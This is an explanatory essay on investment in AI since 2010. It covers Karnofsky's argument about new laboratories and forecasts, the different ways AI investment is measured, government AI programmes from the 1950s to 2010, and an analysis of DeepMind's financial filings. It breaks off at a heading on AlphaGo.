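# Investment in AI since 2010: the new laboratories, the money behind them, and what it implies for the pace of progress

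## Why new AI laboratories mattered to forecasters, and how AI investment is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what people do by thinking, such as recognising a face or translating a page. Computer scientists have worked on it since the 1950s, for much of that time with government money. Between 2010 and 2015, technology companies and private backers set up well-funded laboratories (organisations or company units whose main work is AI research). Forecasters then had to decide how much this new money should change their estimates of AI progress.

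Holden Karnofsky wrote *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) for the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker that was about to make the risks of AI a priority. He listed six major laboratories that had started since 2010: DeepMind, which Google had bought for $500 million; Google Brain; Facebook AI Research; Baidu's Silicon Valley AI Lab; Vicarious, which had reportedly raised $72 million; and OpenAI, whose funders had committed $1 billion. The three sums measure different things, since the first is a purchase price, the second is a running total of money raised, and the third is a pledge. Karnofsky gave no figures for the other three laboratories, which were all units of large companies. He also cited fast-growing attendance at a leading machine-learning conference and a prominent researcher's remark that industry had probably invested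 more in the field in five years than governments ever had.

He used the list to question surveys of AI researchers. The survey he found most useful, which Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom published in 2014, had asked the most-cited living AI scientists when machines would be able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median answers were 2024 for a 10% chance, 2050 for an even chance and 2070 for a 90% chance. Karnofsky's doubt about such dates runs as follows:

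1. Most respondents answer off the cuff, without a model of what drives progress.
2. An off-the-cuff answer may simply extend the field's past pace into the future.
3. The field kept up that past pace with far less money and interest than it has now.
4. If more money and interest bring faster progress, the surveys may put advanced AI too late.

Karnofsky did not argue for the condition that extra money speeds progress up, and the size of the correction depends on it. Take an imaginary respondent who thinks that AI covered a third of the distance to human-level ability in the sixty years to 2016, and so expects the rest to take another 120. Suppose the field now has four times its old average of money and people. If progress rises in proportion, the 120 years shrink to 30. If it rises only with the square root of the inputs, because researchers duplicate each other's work and solve the easy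 problems first, they shrink to 60. (Tom Davidson's later model, which forecasts from research effort instead of calendar years, deals with this relation explicitly.)

It is also unclear whether respondents extrapolate from past progress at all. Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the forecasting evidence for Open Philanthropy in 2016, suspected that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to name a date 10 to 50 years away. From a chart of past predictions, he judged by eye that the median forecast had moved later by about a year every calendar year. Someone who answers this way is not relying on a past rate of progress that would need adjusting for new funding. Muehlhauser had also tried the funding argument in conversation. People sometimes seemed to accept that AI's progress with so little investment was a poor guide to its progress with more, but they barely changed their overall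 estimates. He concluded that those estimates might never have depended on the reasons they had discussed, and acknowledged that the same could be true of his own forecasts.

The argument played a small part in Karnofsky's thinking. It was one of several reservations he had about surveys, and some of the others implied the opposite bias. People who agree to answer questions about advanced AI may be unusually enthusiastic about it, which would make their dates too early. Respondents may also misjudge fields they know little about, in either direction. He thought that these problems together seriously undermined the surveys as evidence.

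His own estimate was at least a 10% chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years (by 2036), meaning AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He called the 10% moderately robust, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%. He put much more weight on recent results in deep learning (the training of many-layered networks on large amounts of data) and on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, about which problems remained unsolved. They had found no problem that would clearly need decades of trial and error. He mentioned funding again in this part of his argument, but only as a reason to expect that more people would explore what deep learning could do. His estimate would probably have been the same without the point about new laboratories.

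### Investment as a cause of progress and as a sign of belief

In *Funding of AI Research* (last updated in February 2017), the research group AI Impacts, which gathers evidence for AI forecasting, gave two reasons to track investment in AI. Investment is an input to progress, so it may help to predict progress. It also shows how promising investors think AI is. Karnofsky's argument holds only if investment is a cause of progress.

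Money drives AI progress in two main ways. A laboratory can buy more training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). It can also pay for researchers, and the computers they experiment on, to find better methods. Improvements that let a laboratory reach the same result with less training compute are called algorithmic progress. Spending is linked to results by scaling laws, which are regular relationships researchers have measured between a model's error and its size, data or training compute. Typically the error falls by a constant proportion each time compute grows by a constant factor. If ten times the compute cut the error by a fifth, cutting the remaining error by another fifth would take a hundred times the original compute. Steady gains can therefore require steeply rising budgets. Epoch AI, a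 research institute that collects data on the industry, says in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) that growth in compute has driven much of AI's progress so far, and that sustaining this growth takes exponentially increasing capital.

Investment is harder to interpret as a sign of belief. Investors want a return, and a useful product can provide one long before AI transforms anything, so a high share price is not a forecast of transformative AI. Investors also learn about the field partly from the same researchers who answer surveys, so their optimism is weak independent evidence. The DeepMind purchase shows how much an investment's value as a sign of belief can differ from its contribution to research. Google's willingness to pay $500 million was strong evidence of what it thought the laboratory was worth, but a purchase price goes to the previous owners and does not itself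 pay for experiments.

Progress also attracts investment. Muehlhauser cites Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who argued that several uses of AI had recently become good enough to sell. After that point, even a small improvement is worth a lot of money, so investors put in more, which pays for further improvement. If he is right, the new laboratories were partly a result of earlier progress, and a forecaster who counts both the breakthroughs and the money that followed them may be using some of the same evidence twice.

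### What people count as AI investment

Writers use "AI investment" to mean at least five things: equity deals, a laboratory's yearly budget, the cost of one training run, capital expenditure, and public research budgets.

Equity deals, in which investors pay for shares in a company, have the longest convenient record. In its snapshot for 2016, AI Impacts reported 658 deals with AI start-ups, worth about $5 billion. The value had been growing by around 50% a year and the number of deals by around 30%. The figures came from the data company CB Insights, and AI Impacts had not checked them. They covered firms that apply AI to fields such as medicine or advertising as well as firms that develop it. Earlier in 2016, CB Insights had published a count limited to start-ups that mainly develop AI, which found only $310 million of funding in 2015. That was down from $394 million in 2014, but funding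 would have risen if not for a single $103.5 million round in 2014.

The usual source for AI investment figures today is the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The *AI Index Report 2026* puts global corporate investment in AI at $581.69 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. The total includes mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, public share offerings, and private investment such as venture capital. Private investment alone came to $344.66 billion.

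| Count | What it covers | 2015 | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB Insights, narrow | Start-ups that mainly develop AI | $0.31bn | – | – |
| CB Insights, broad, via AI Impacts | Also start-ups that apply AI | about $3bn* | about $5bn | – |
| Stanford HAI | Private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes, public offerings | $25.43bn | $33.82bn | $581.69bn |

*Worked back from the growth of about 60% that CB Insights reported for 2016.

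The 2015 total varies by a factor of about eighty depending on the definition of AI investment. Within Stanford's series, investment rose about seventeenfold, or 37% a year. Comparing the 2016 figure of $5 billion with the 2025 figure of $581.69 billion would suggest a rise of more than a hundredfold, but most of that difference comes from the change in definition.

Even a consistent series of deals is a rough guide to research. More than a third of the 2025 total, $214.44 billion, consists of mergers and acquisitions, in which much of the money passes from one owner to another. About two-fifths of the private investment went to the category that includes AI models, research and infrastructure. Stanford's total also fell by 44% between 2021 and 2023, while OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Our World in Data's *Global external corporate deals involving AI companies, by type* (2026), which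 republishes the series, warns that single large deals and general economic conditions such as interest rates can move it. The series also omits companies' internal research, their capital expenditure and public funding. It therefore leaves out the work of Google Brain, Facebook AI Research and Baidu's laboratory, half of Karnofsky's list, which their parent companies funded.

Our World in Data adjusts each year's investment for inflation and reports it in 2021 prices. It uses US consumer prices because there is no price index for AI. The adjusted figures measure what investors gave up, in ordinary goods and services, to put money into AI. They do not measure how much computing the money bought. Some crucial AI technology has become much cheaper, so an inflation-adjusted dollar bought more of it in 2025 than in 2013.

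A laboratory's yearly budget is a closer measure of its research. It covers salaries as well as computing, but it usually also includes the cost of serving customers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published detailed accounts in October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, and estimates that at least $5.93 billion of it went on training, research and internal use. The split is an estimate because Anthropic runs its computers as one shared pool and does not disclose how it divides them. A company that owns a laboratory need not publish even this much about it. A laboratory may also spend money long after raising it in an equity deal. According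 to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion.

The cost of a model is most often given as the cost of one training run, which is a small part of the total. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. The final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of spending on research computing at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. The OpenAI figure is based on investor documents that journalists had seen, which Epoch AI cautions are not completely reliable.

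Outsiders usually have to work the cost of a run out for themselves, and Denain and Wu use this formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (chip's peak FLOP per second × share of the peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For a run of 10²⁵ FLOP on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the assumed ranges (15% to 35% of peak performance, $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour) give a cost of $12 million to $56 million. This excludes staff and experiments. The cost of the final run can also fall while the total cost of development rises. GPT-5's final run used less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall.

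Capital expenditure (capex) is money that a company spends on lasting assets, here mostly data centres and chips. It produces the largest totals. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the biggest cloud companies were expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026. Some of that pays for leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems. Epoch AI's estimate suggests that most of the computing power does not go to the leading laboratories. Cloud companies have many other customers, and products of their own to run. Capex also leaves out researchers' pay, and it counts the price of a building up front, although the building will be used for years.

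Vague labels make public spending on AI research hard to measure. AI Impacts tracked the division of the US National Science Foundation that funds AI, whose budget grew by about 9% a year over two decades to an estimated $195 million in 2016. But AI was only one of the division's three programmes, and an earlier attempt to isolate AI's share simply divided the 2011 budget by three, which gave $56 million. Government announcements are even less useful for measuring research spending. The $15 billion that China announced in 2016 was a target for the size of its AI market, with no stated research budget.

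Adding these measures together counts some money several times. Suppose that Google pays $1 billion for new shares in Anthropic, Anthropic spends it on Google's cloud service, and Google spends the proceeds on chips. The same billion is then counted as an equity deal, as part of a laboratory's budget and as capex, and any part of it spent on a final training run is counted a fourth time. Such deals are now common. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Google has committed up to $40 billion to Anthropic, which has committed about $114.5 billion to Google for cloud computing. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, which has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, describes similar loops among chip makers, cloud companies and AI start-ups.

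The loops also make investment weaker evidence of what investors believe about AI. ProMarket points out that when a cloud company buys shares in its own customer, the money returns as cloud revenue and the shares can also rise in value, so the purchase may pay off for reasons that have little to do with how capable AI becomes. Forecasters can learn more about investors' expectations from buyers that sell nothing to the laboratory. The most useful figure for Karnofsky's argument is laboratories' spending on researchers and research computing, but this is also the figure they publish least often.

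## Government programmes from 1956 to 2010

Karnofsky's argument depends on comparing the money behind the new laboratories with the money AI had before them. Most of the earlier money came from governments, mainly the US military, though private donors and companies funded the very beginning. In 1955 four researchers, including the mathematicians John McCarthy and Claude Shannon, asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support a summer workshop on thinking machines at Dartmouth College, and the foundation gave $7,500. When McCarthy and Marvin Minsky started an AI project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1957, a military-funded electronics laboratory there gave them "a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch". These details come from the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a review of how US public funding contributed to computing.

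Government funding for AI increased in 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. The office concentrated its AI money on MIT, Carnegie Mellon, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute, and left researchers largely free to choose their problems. The sums were still small by later standards. Project MAC, a large computing project at MIT, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. That share was worth roughly $6 million a year in 2015 prices. According to a history of the office from CRA, an association of computing researchers, AI "virtually owes its progress" to this support. The National Research Council also credits DARPA with turning a handful of projects into a discipline.

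Government support came with stricter terms after 1969. Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which limited the Pentagon to funding research with a direct military use. AI was also given its own line in the office's budget, which the office's managers then had to defend. Funding for the main centres hardly fell, but DARPA wanted more reports and more tangible results.

In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, who ran DARPA's computing office, committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. He wanted them to recognise 10,000 words from any speaker, but his advisers reduced the target to 1,000 words from a few speakers in a quiet room. HARPY, a system from Carnegie Mellon, came close to the reduced target and may have beaten it, but nobody had settled beforehand how to run the test. Some managers judged the programme a failure, and DARPA dropped the planned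 five-year follow-up. *Allen Newell Interview* (Newell, 1991) describes how George Heilmeier, DARPA's director in the mid-1970s, tried to cut AI research, and speech recognition in particular.

In Britain the cuts went deeper. The research council that funded university science asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician with no background in AI, to survey the field. His 1973 report argued that AI's apparent successes came from ordinary modelling in older disciplines, and was especially harsh about robotics. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search multiplies with each added element, so a method that works on a small puzzle can fail on a slightly larger one. The council then withdrew support from most AI research, and only a few universities kept substantial groups. Lighthill's effect in America is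 disputed. The National Research Council links his report to a Pentagon review that moved money out of robotics and towards military missions, but it also quotes Saul Amarel, a leading American AI researcher, who said "it didn't affect this country".

### The three programmes of the 1980s

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry brought large budgets back to the field. In 1982 it launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason over large stores of knowledge. The planners chose logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers questions by deduction from them. They wanted a machine that could perform between 100 million and one billion logical inferences per second, at a time when a typical workstation performed about 100,000. The plan set aside three years for basic research, four for components and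 three for a working prototype.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran until 1994 and cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million, far less than its reputation at the time suggested. IBM spent $1.5 billion on research and development in 1982 alone. The Japanese researchers built five parallel computers, a programming language for them, a database system, a theorem prover and a program for legal reasoning. They also trained a generation of computer scientists. A committee appointed by the trade ministry, which funded the project, found that it had made major contributions to computing, but the committee had an interest in justifying the project. Hardly anyone bought the machines, because ordinary processors improved so quickly that standard workstations became faster than them. The design was also flawed, because to run many processes at once the language had to commit to one applicable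 rule and discard the alternatives, which gave up much of the searching that had made logic programming attractive. The ministry stopped funding computer research on this scale when the project ended.

Partly out of fear of Japan, DARPA announced the Strategic Computing programme in 1983 and planned to spend $1 billion on it over ten years. It wanted better machine vision, speech, language and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists), and the chips and parallel computers to run them. DARPA planned three military applications to guide the research: an assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless vehicle for the Army and a battle-management system for the Navy. About 60% of the money went to industry, much of it to established defence contractors.

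Federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, according to figures in the National Research Council's review. Strategic Computing supplied $435 million of the $1.05 billion total for those five years. Nearly all the growth in the programme's AI funding went into applied work, and contractors struggled to meet the published milestones because the AI did not work well enough or they could not fit it into larger systems. DARPA then shifted its interest to high-performance computing for problems such as weather modelling. Roland and Shiman's history, *Strategic Computing* (2002), credits the programme with real advances in computing but not with achieving machine intelligence, its organising goal.

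DARPA's supporters nevertheless claim a large return on its AI spending as a whole. The military used a planning program called DART to schedule the movement of troops and supplies in the Gulf War of 1990–91. The US Department of Commerce's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry*, from the mid-1990s, repeats a report that DART saved more than DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The National Research Council traces a similar claim to a former director of DARPA, who was not a neutral judge. Even if the claim is right, it shows that the research was good value, not that it met its goals.

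Britain considered joining the Japanese project and sent a delegation to Tokyo in 1981, but it set up the Alvey programme instead. Alvey ran from 1984 to 1990 on about £350 million, roughly £200 million from the government and the rest from companies. It covered chip design, software engineering and human–computer interfaces as well as "intelligent knowledge-based systems", so AI received only part of the budget. Its main purpose was to make British computer firms competitive by having them do research with universities and with each other. The collaborations produced plenty of research and revived academic AI after the Lighthill cuts, but they did not make the industry competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu agreed to buy control of ICL, the country's largest computer maker. The government did not fund a successor of the same size, and British groups turned increasingly to European schemes.

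Commercial AI was meanwhile booming too. Expert systems had grown out of university projects such as MYCIN, which advised doctors on blood infections. Digital Equipment Corporation was using one to configure its computers. Some start-ups sold software for building these systems, and others sold expensive computers designed for LISP, the main AI programming language. The market for LISP machines collapsed in the late 1980s, when cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. Buyers also found that a small change in a company's practice could make a system useless until someone rewrote its rules. The Commerce Department examined the accounts of four publicly traded AI vendors and found that they lost $106 million on revenues of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. Yet customers went on buying the software, and AI vendors' total sales in North America more than doubled over the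 same period, to a little over $200 million.

### Public funding after the boom

US government support also shrank. The Commerce Department estimated federal spending on AI research at about $150 million a year between 1989 and 1994, a little over half the 1988 figure, though the two counts may define AI differently. Defence accounted for $125 million of this. The department warned that companies would "not come close" to replacing the lost military money, particularly in basic research. Companies were then spending perhaps $50–100 million a year on internal AI research.

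The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, moved in the other direction. The 9% yearly growth that AI Impacts found in the budget of its Information and Intelligent Systems division implies a starting point of about $34 million in 1996. The growth was uneven:

| Year | Division's budget |
|---|---|
| 1996 | about $34m (implied by 9% growth) |
| 2009 | $150.9m |
| 2011 | $169.1m |
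| 2013 | $176.2m |
| 2015 | $194.6m |
| 2017 (requested) | $207.2m |

The main civilian source of American AI funding grew by an average of about 12% a year until 2009, helped by a single jump of 60% in 2003. After that, while companies were setting up their new laboratories, it grew by 4% a year, or a little over 2% after inflation. Only part of this money went to AI.

### Did industry outspend every government in five years?

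In 2016 Karnofsky quoted a remark that industry had probably invested more in AI in five years than governments had since the 1950s. The remark included no figures. A year earlier, a commenter on an internet forum had attributed a very similar statement to Stuart Russell. Another commenter doubted it, because five years of company spending would have to exceed half a century of government spending, including DARPA projects and the Fifth Generation. Nobody in the exchange added up the two amounts.

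Government spending on AI before 1963 was negligible, so this rough calculation covers 1963 to 2015. The table below converts each sum to 2015 dollars using US consumer prices. The low case counts only what is clearly AI research, and the high case deliberately errs towards overstating government spending.

| Government spending | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 1963–83 | $0.5bn | $2.7bn | Low: four centres, each with Project MAC's AI budget. High: the 1984 level, without Strategic Computing, in every year |
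| US, 1984–88 | $2.2bn | $2.2bn | Federal AI research, with Strategic Computing |
| US, 1989–94 | $1.6bn | $1.6bn | $150m a year |
| NSF, 1996–2015 | $0.8bn | $2.5bn | A third of the division, or all of it |
| US defence, 1995–2015 | $2.0bn | $12.0bn | Low: DARPA's $60m intelligent-systems programme of 1995, continued. High: about $0.6bn a year |
| Other governments | $0.6bn | $21.0bn | Low: the Fifth Generation only. High: as much as the US |
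| **Total** | **$7.7bn** | **$42.0bn** | |

Recent defence spending is the least certain entry. Acquisition Talk's *CRS report on artificial intelligence, China, and acquisition* (2019) cites an estimate that the Pentagon's AI funding had risen sevenfold in four years, to just over $4 billion in the 2020 budget request. That implies about $0.6 billion for 2016. The high case applies this level to every year from 1995, which is surely too much for the 1990s. The estimate of Pentagon funding is also shaky, because the Pentagon has no budget line for AI and spreads the work across many programmes.

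The relevant years for industry are 2011 to 2015. Five years at the 2014 level of the narrow CB Insights count would total about $2 billion. The broad count, which AI Impacts reports grew more than eightfold between 2012 and 2016, gives about $7 billion, assuming steady growth in the missing years. Stanford's total for all corporate deals gives roughly $80 billion if its 2015–16 growth rate is extended backwards.

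The speaker was probably thinking mainly of what Google, Microsoft, IBM, Facebook and Baidu spent on their own researchers. These counts omit that spending, so the table adds a case that assumes it was $1 billion a year.

| Industry spending, 2011–15 | Total | More than $7.7bn? | More than $42bn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-ups that mainly develop AI | about $2bn | No | No |
| All AI start-ups | about $7bn | Just short | No |
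| All AI start-ups, plus $1bn a year of internal research | about $12bn | Yes | No |
| All corporate deals, including takeovers | about $80bn | Yes | Yes |

If the low government total is right, the claim holds as long as internal research adds $0.7 billion to industry's side, or $140 million a year. That would pay for 280 researchers at $500,000 each, including their computers, and the large technology companies almost certainly employed more than that. If the high total is right, the companies would have needed to spend $7 billion a year, enough for 14,000 such researchers, which is hard to believe for that period. The claim would then hold only if industry's side included takeovers, which are not very comparable to research grants.

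Before adjustment for inflation, the low estimate of government investment is only about $4.7 billion, less than the investment in start-ups alone. Simply adding up old budgets would therefore have made the claim look stronger than it was. The claim was plausible if "government investment" meant identifiable AI research and "industry" included big companies' spending on their own staff, but doubtful if government investment included every military project that used AI.

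Karnofsky's argument doesn't depend on the claim about total spending, because it needs only a higher annual rate. Spread over 53 years, the government figures average between $0.15 billion and $0.8 billion a year. The broad count of start-up funding averages $1.4 billion a year, about two to ten times as much, without including companies' internal research. The comparison somewhat overstates the increase, because it leaves out what companies spent on AI in earlier decades and because start-ups also spend money on sales and administration. Still, the new money was large enough to matter if a lack of money had been holding AI back.

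### Why the programmes fell short

The 1980s give reason to doubt that proviso. A forecaster in 1988, reasoning as Karnofsky did in 2016, could have expected progress to speed up. American federal funding had grown 2.6-fold in four years, two other governments had started national programmes, and companies were buying expert systems. The following decade brought useful products, but none of the general reasoning machines that the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programmes were designed to produce.

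One explanation is that the methods were wrong. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, argues that programs which mastered "toy problems", such as moving wooden blocks around a table, could not handle the many more complications of a freight yard. Expert systems had a related weakness because people had to write and maintain every rule. A larger budget could buy more rules, but each new rule had to work with the existing ones, so the task became harder as the system grew. This explanation fits expert systems and the Fifth Generation well. It also explains why extra money did so little, so it is the most important explanation for anyone forecasting from budgets.

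Slow hardware is a less complete explanation. Computers of the time were certainly too slow for some methods that later worked. But the Fifth Generation and the LISP-machine companies had invested in faster hardware, and they lost to general-purpose chips that improved without AI funding. Faster computers also would not have fixed an expert system's missing or outdated rules. Hardware mattered most for methods that learn from data, which received little of the money. The Commerce Department described neural networks, the predecessors of today's systems, as "long neglected".

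Others blame the goals. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how DARPA's early computing managers sought benefits to the country that included a benefit to the military, while some later directors took a narrower view of military usefulness. Strategic Computing then tied unsolved research problems to public trials with set dates. Roland calls one part of the driverless vehicle's story "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". This kind of pressure can explain why DARPA cancelled its first speech programme despite HARPY's results. It is a much less convincing explanation for the failure of the Fifth Generation, whose researchers had a decade of steady funding and still chose an approach that did not work. Fixed targets were also not always harmful. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it agreed the tests with researchers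 in advance and held yearly evaluations, and the best techniques spread quickly between groups. Critics said this narrowed the range of ideas people tried.

The budgets may also have been too small for the programmes' ambitions. Strategic Computing planned to spend an average of $100 million a year on everything from chips to battle management, and the Fifth Generation spent about a quarter of that. Failure at this level of spending does not show that budgets a hundred times larger would fail. But more money would not have solved the problem with hand-written rules, so small budgets cannot fully explain the failures.

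Speech recognition is the best case for separating these causes, because it eventually succeeded. During DARPA's first speech programme, James and Janet Baker, two graduate students at Carnegie Mellon, replaced the rules of grammar with statistics about which sounds and words tend to follow one another. Their method soon outperformed its rivals, but at IBM later in the 1970s their program needed about an hour on a large computer to decode one sentence. In 1997 their company, Dragon Systems, released a program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words that took continuous dictation on a desktop computer. The right method had existed for more than twenty years, and DARPA had paid for much of the early work, but the Bakers had to wait for cheaper computing, which came mostly from the general computer industry.

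## Google's two laboratories, DeepMind and Google Brain

Google owned two of the six laboratories on Karnofsky's list. It started Google Brain in 2011 and bought DeepMind, a London start-up, in January 2014. Researchers at both could use some of the largest data centres in the world, an advantage the Bakers never had. DeepMind's spending is unusually easy to follow because British law requires it to file accounts every year, but Google never published a budget for Google Brain.

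### DeepMind before the sale

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. *DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, an entry in the business register CompTrack, dates the company's incorporation to 23 September 2010, under the name Friars 2022 Limited. Few investors were interested in AGI at the time. Hassabis met Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, through a futurist conference that Thiel sponsored, and Thiel paid $2.3 million for almost half the company.

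These details come from 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), a Chinese essay based on a biography of Hassabis and a documentary. Its author calls the essay mostly gossip. *DeepMind往事* also reports that Elon Musk invested $5 million and that DeepMind raised $25 million in 2013, more than half of it from the Hong Kong businessman Li Ka-shing. Musk later helped to found OpenAI, partly as a counterweight to Google.

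DeepMind reportedly had about £13.7 million in cash at the end of 2012. A year later it had £32.0 million, despite losing £6.6 million in 2013. At that rate its cash would have lasted almost five years, so a shortage of money did not force it to sell to Google. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), Hassabis was tired of proving the company's value to one investor after another. Google offered him computing power and the freedom to keep running the laboratory himself.

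Reports of the price range from $500 million, given by Karnofsky, to roughly $660 million. The finance magazine CFO gives about $600 million and 虎嗅网 gives $650 million. The highest figure is converted from about £400 million at the exchange rate of the time, and comes from a Guardian report relayed in the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua's *Google змінює керівництво DeepMind на тлі нової хвилі боротьби за штучний інтелект*. Thiel's investment had valued the company at around $5 million, so its price had risen about a hundredfold in under four years.

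### What DeepMind spent

The table gives DeepMind's results in millions of pounds. "Administrative expenses" covers nearly all its running costs, including research.

| Year | Administrative expenses | Turnover | Profit or loss | Staff costs | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 38.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2015 | 54.2 | – | – | – | – |
| 2016 | 164 | 40 | – | 105 | – |
| 2017 | 334 | 54 | −302 | 200 | about 700 |
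| 2018 | 568 | 103 | −470 | 398 | – |
| 2019 | 717 | 266 | −477 | 468 | – |
| 2020 | 780 | 826 | 44 | – | about 1,000 |
| 2021 | 1,254 | 1,365 | 102 | 969 | over 1,000 |
| 2022 | 1,010 | 1,081 | 61 | 595 | – |
| 2023 | 1,391 | 1,527 | 113 | 826 | – |
| 2024 | 1,114 | 1,325 | 174 | 1,012 | – |

Most of these figures come from DeepMind's own filings, including its expenses for 2014 and 2015 (DeepMind, 2016) and for 2016 and 2017. The staff costs for 2016 to 2019 come from press reports on the filings: eFinancialCareers' *This is how much Google pays people at DeepMind in London* (2018) for 2016 and 2017, Bloomberg's *Alphabet’s DeepMind Takes on Billion-Dollar Debt and Loses $572 Million* for 2018, and The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* for 2019. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit* puts the 2019 staff costs slightly higher, at £473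 million. DeepMind does not report its headcount. Hassabis gave the figure of 700 in 2017, according to Business Insider, and the later figures are journalists' estimates. The accounts for 2025 were due by 30 September 2026.

Expenses rose 29-fold between 2014 and 2024, an average of 40% a year, or about 36% after inflation. They grew by 65% a year until 2021 and then shrank by about 4% a year. Over the eleven years they totalled £7.4 billion, or about $8.2 billion in 2015 prices. That is slightly more than the low estimate of total government spending on AI between 1963 and 2015 ($7.7 billion), but far below the high estimate ($42 billion).

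Almost all of this spending came after Karnofsky made his argument. In 2015 DeepMind spent about $83 million, less than half the budget of the National Science Foundation division that funds AI. Treating the $500 million purchase price as DeepMind's yearly research spending would have overestimated it sixfold, but assuming that spending would stay at its 2015 level would have been a much bigger mistake about the next five years.

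Higher pay accounts for much of the increase. Staff costs rose 2.3-fold between 2017 and 2019, while the number of employees rose only about 1.4-fold, from 700 to roughly 1,000, so the cost per person rose from about £290,000 to £470,000. The comparison is rough because the second headcount dates from late 2020 and staff costs include benefits and travel as well as salaries. But it fits The Standard's explanation that leading researchers could ask for more than $1 million a year because Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft also wanted them.

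This matters for Karnofsky's argument because doubling spending need not double the amount of research. When several laboratories compete for the same few hundred specialists, some of the new money only raises the specialists' pay. The effect should weaken over time because high salaries attract students and researchers from other fields.

The swings in DeepMind's expenses since 2021 have more to do with accounting than with research. Expenses fell by £244 million in 2022, which DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) attributes to lower staff costs, including pay in shares. The cost of share awards can change a great deal even when the number of researchers stays the same.

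DeepMind's total expenses fell by £277 million in 2024 even though staff costs rose by £186 million, according to its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for that year. All other costs together dropped from £564 million to £102 million. DeepMind attributes the fall to smaller "recharges", the costs that other companies in the group pass on to it, but does not specify which costs these were. One plausible explanation is that Alphabet, Google's parent company, began to record more of the laboratory's computing costs elsewhere.

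DeepMind does not own the computers that train its models. All the information technology on its books originally cost £709,000 and now has a book value of zero. The company used 7.4 million kilowatt-hours of energy in 2024, including heating, or an average of about 840 kilowatts. A large training cluster uses many times that. The accounts therefore show what Alphabet charged to one British company, which may be much less than the full cost of DeepMind's research.

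### Why DeepMind reports a profit

DeepMind has reported a profit every year since 2020, but all its revenue comes from other Alphabet companies, which pay it for research and development. DeepMind calculates the fee by adding a margin to its expenses. This more or less guarantees a profit, and if the margin stays the same, the profit grows as DeepMind spends more. Since 2020 the fee has exceeded expenses by 6% to 19%.

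DeepMind moved from losses to profits after a reorganisation of the group. On 31 October 2019 it transferred its intellectual property, which had no value on its books, to another Alphabet company. Filings at Companies House, the British company registry, show that a new holding company took direct control of DeepMind a few days later. In 2020 DeepMind received £826 million from the group, three times as much as the year before, although its expenses rose by less than a tenth. It had apparently stopped owning inventions that lost money and started doing research under contract, so its profits would not show how much Google earned from that research.

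Before 2020, Alphabet paid for much of the research with loans. DeepMind had debts of £1.04 billion at the end of 2018, and City AM's *Google-owned AI firm Deepmind suffers ballooning losses as debt mounts* reports that it owed £883 million of this to Alphabet. In 2019, according to CFO, Google waived £1.1 billion of loans and interest. The loans had paid for work in earlier years, and the table already includes those costs, so adding the waived debt to the expenses would count the same money twice.

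The waiver is weak evidence of Google's commitment to DeepMind, although CFO quotes a comment from Business Insider that it "underscores" that commitment. Alphabet owned DeepMind and was unlikely to get the money back from anyone else. It had shown more commitment when it made the loans. DeepMind has since sent money back through a £175 million dividend, reported in its *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2024).

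### What the money bought: AlphaGo

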